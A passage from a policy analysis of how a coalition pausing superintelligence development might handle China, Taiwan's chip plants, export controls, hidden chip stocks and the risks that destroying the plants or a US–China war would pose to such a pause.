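Governments might also have selfish reasons to stop. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would make war between great powers more likely and could end in loss of control over the AI. A country that accepted this would prefer that everyone stop, and would race only because it expected others to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests, although it finds that conditions do not yet favour one. If China's leaders knew these arguments, they would have some reason to believe that the coalition meant what it said.

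However, a halt by the coalition alone might not last. If China kept training more powerful models, waiting would improve its position and *R* could become negative. That would reduce its reasons to attack Taiwan but alarm the coalition. MIRI warns that members with their own computing hardware might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not sure they could stop an outsider. They could also attack China's data centres. A stable peace would require China to slow down too, even if it never formally joined the agreement.

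### Ordinary chips and China's own plants

The coalition could preserve some of the silicon shield by continuing to sell China ordinary chips. If this kept the supply loss *L* at 12 instead of 3, the case against attacking under a cut-off would rise from 48 to 57, still short of the 65 in favour when China believed the threat. On these numbers, *L* would have to exceed 20 for waiting to be better than attacking.

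This trade also gives the coalition a reason to spare Taiwan's older plants. Their chips do little to help China train advanced AI. If China expected to keep receiving them in peacetime but lose them in any invasion, it would have more reason to wait. A ban on everything made at 28 nm or better would weaken that reason, especially as Chinese companies learned to make more of these chips themselves.

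If Taiwan destroyed its leading-edge plants, China's own plants would become far more important. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's AI chips. Without them, Huawei's share would rise from 6% to about 60% even if it produced no more than before. An embargo on parts might halve Huawei's production, but Huawei would still make more than 40% of the remaining chips. New plants in Arizona and more production by Samsung or Intel would reduce this share over time, if they could get the packaging they needed.

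China would still have very few new chips, but so would everyone else. China could sell some to countries outside the coalition without requiring inspections, and the coalition would face a rival supplier it could not monitor. The shortage would also give Beijing more reason to invest in its own chipmaking machines. ORF Middle East interprets China's EUV prototype, which Reuters reported in December 2025, as a sign that prolonged pressure can speed up a country's own innovation.

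Coalition members might want to attack China's chip plants as well, a threat McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to make. Members of the MIRI agreement could call such an attack a protective action if they had credible evidence that the plants supported a superintelligence project. But bombing factories on the Chinese mainland would greatly increase the danger of nuclear war.

### What destroyed plants would mean for a pause

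A coalition can control AI chips because so few companies and plants make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms. By comparison, each of the goods restricted by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants are necessary for AI chips. Inspectors could track each new chip from its plant to the data centre that used it. Barnett calls this concentration a "governance asset" and urges governments to preserve it.

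Destroying Taiwan's plants might help the pause, since far fewer new chips would be made. Scher and colleagues suggest a ban on all new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. But a chip shortage would not be enough to stop AI progress unless governments restricted research too, because the chips already in data centres would still work and better training methods would let developers do more with them. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after three years the same chips could do work that had previously required 27 times as many.

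The coalition would also lose its best means of attracting members, because it could no longer promise them a steady supply of new chips and would have few to withhold from outsiders. Members' existing chips would wear out too, so they might lose interest in an agreement that required intrusive inspections but brought them little hardware. Poorer countries that had joined in the hope of access to AI would be affected sooner than rich countries with large stocks of chips.

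Rebuilding could make the chip supply harder to control. After losing Taiwan's plants, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union would want secure production at home. Inspectors would have more sites to watch, and governments would face pressure to approve new plants quickly. Barnett recommends selling advanced chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections. Most of Taiwan's current partners might meet that condition, but a government short of chips might be less careful about what it bought and from whom.

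Hidden chips would also become a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. If few new chips were coming, these would be worth more and their owners would have more reason to hide them. The paper describes hidden stocks as the hardest part of enforcement even now, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

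The war could harm the pause even more than the loss of the plants would. Barnett expects a direct conflict between the United States and China to make basic diplomacy impossible, let alone talks on inspecting each other's AI projects. Both governments might also decide that stronger AI was their best hope of winning. The coalition could then restart, during the war, the AI work it had halted to prevent a catastrophe.

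These dangers give the coalition a strong interest in keeping Taiwan's plants intact if someone it trusts controls them. It would have an even stronger interest in stopping the plants from making AI chips for an occupier that rejected its rules. People who believed that superintelligence might kill everyone could accept destroying the plants to reduce that risk. China would therefore have more reason to believe their threat to destroy the plants than the same threat from Taiwan's leaders, who might hope to save the industry under occupation.

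The coalition could first ask ASML to shut off the EUV machines, because this would leave a chance of restarting production under inspection if China later withdrew. If China found a way to restart them without ASML, the coalition would have to decide whether to bomb the plants. By then, bombing them would mean attacking Chinese forces on the island.
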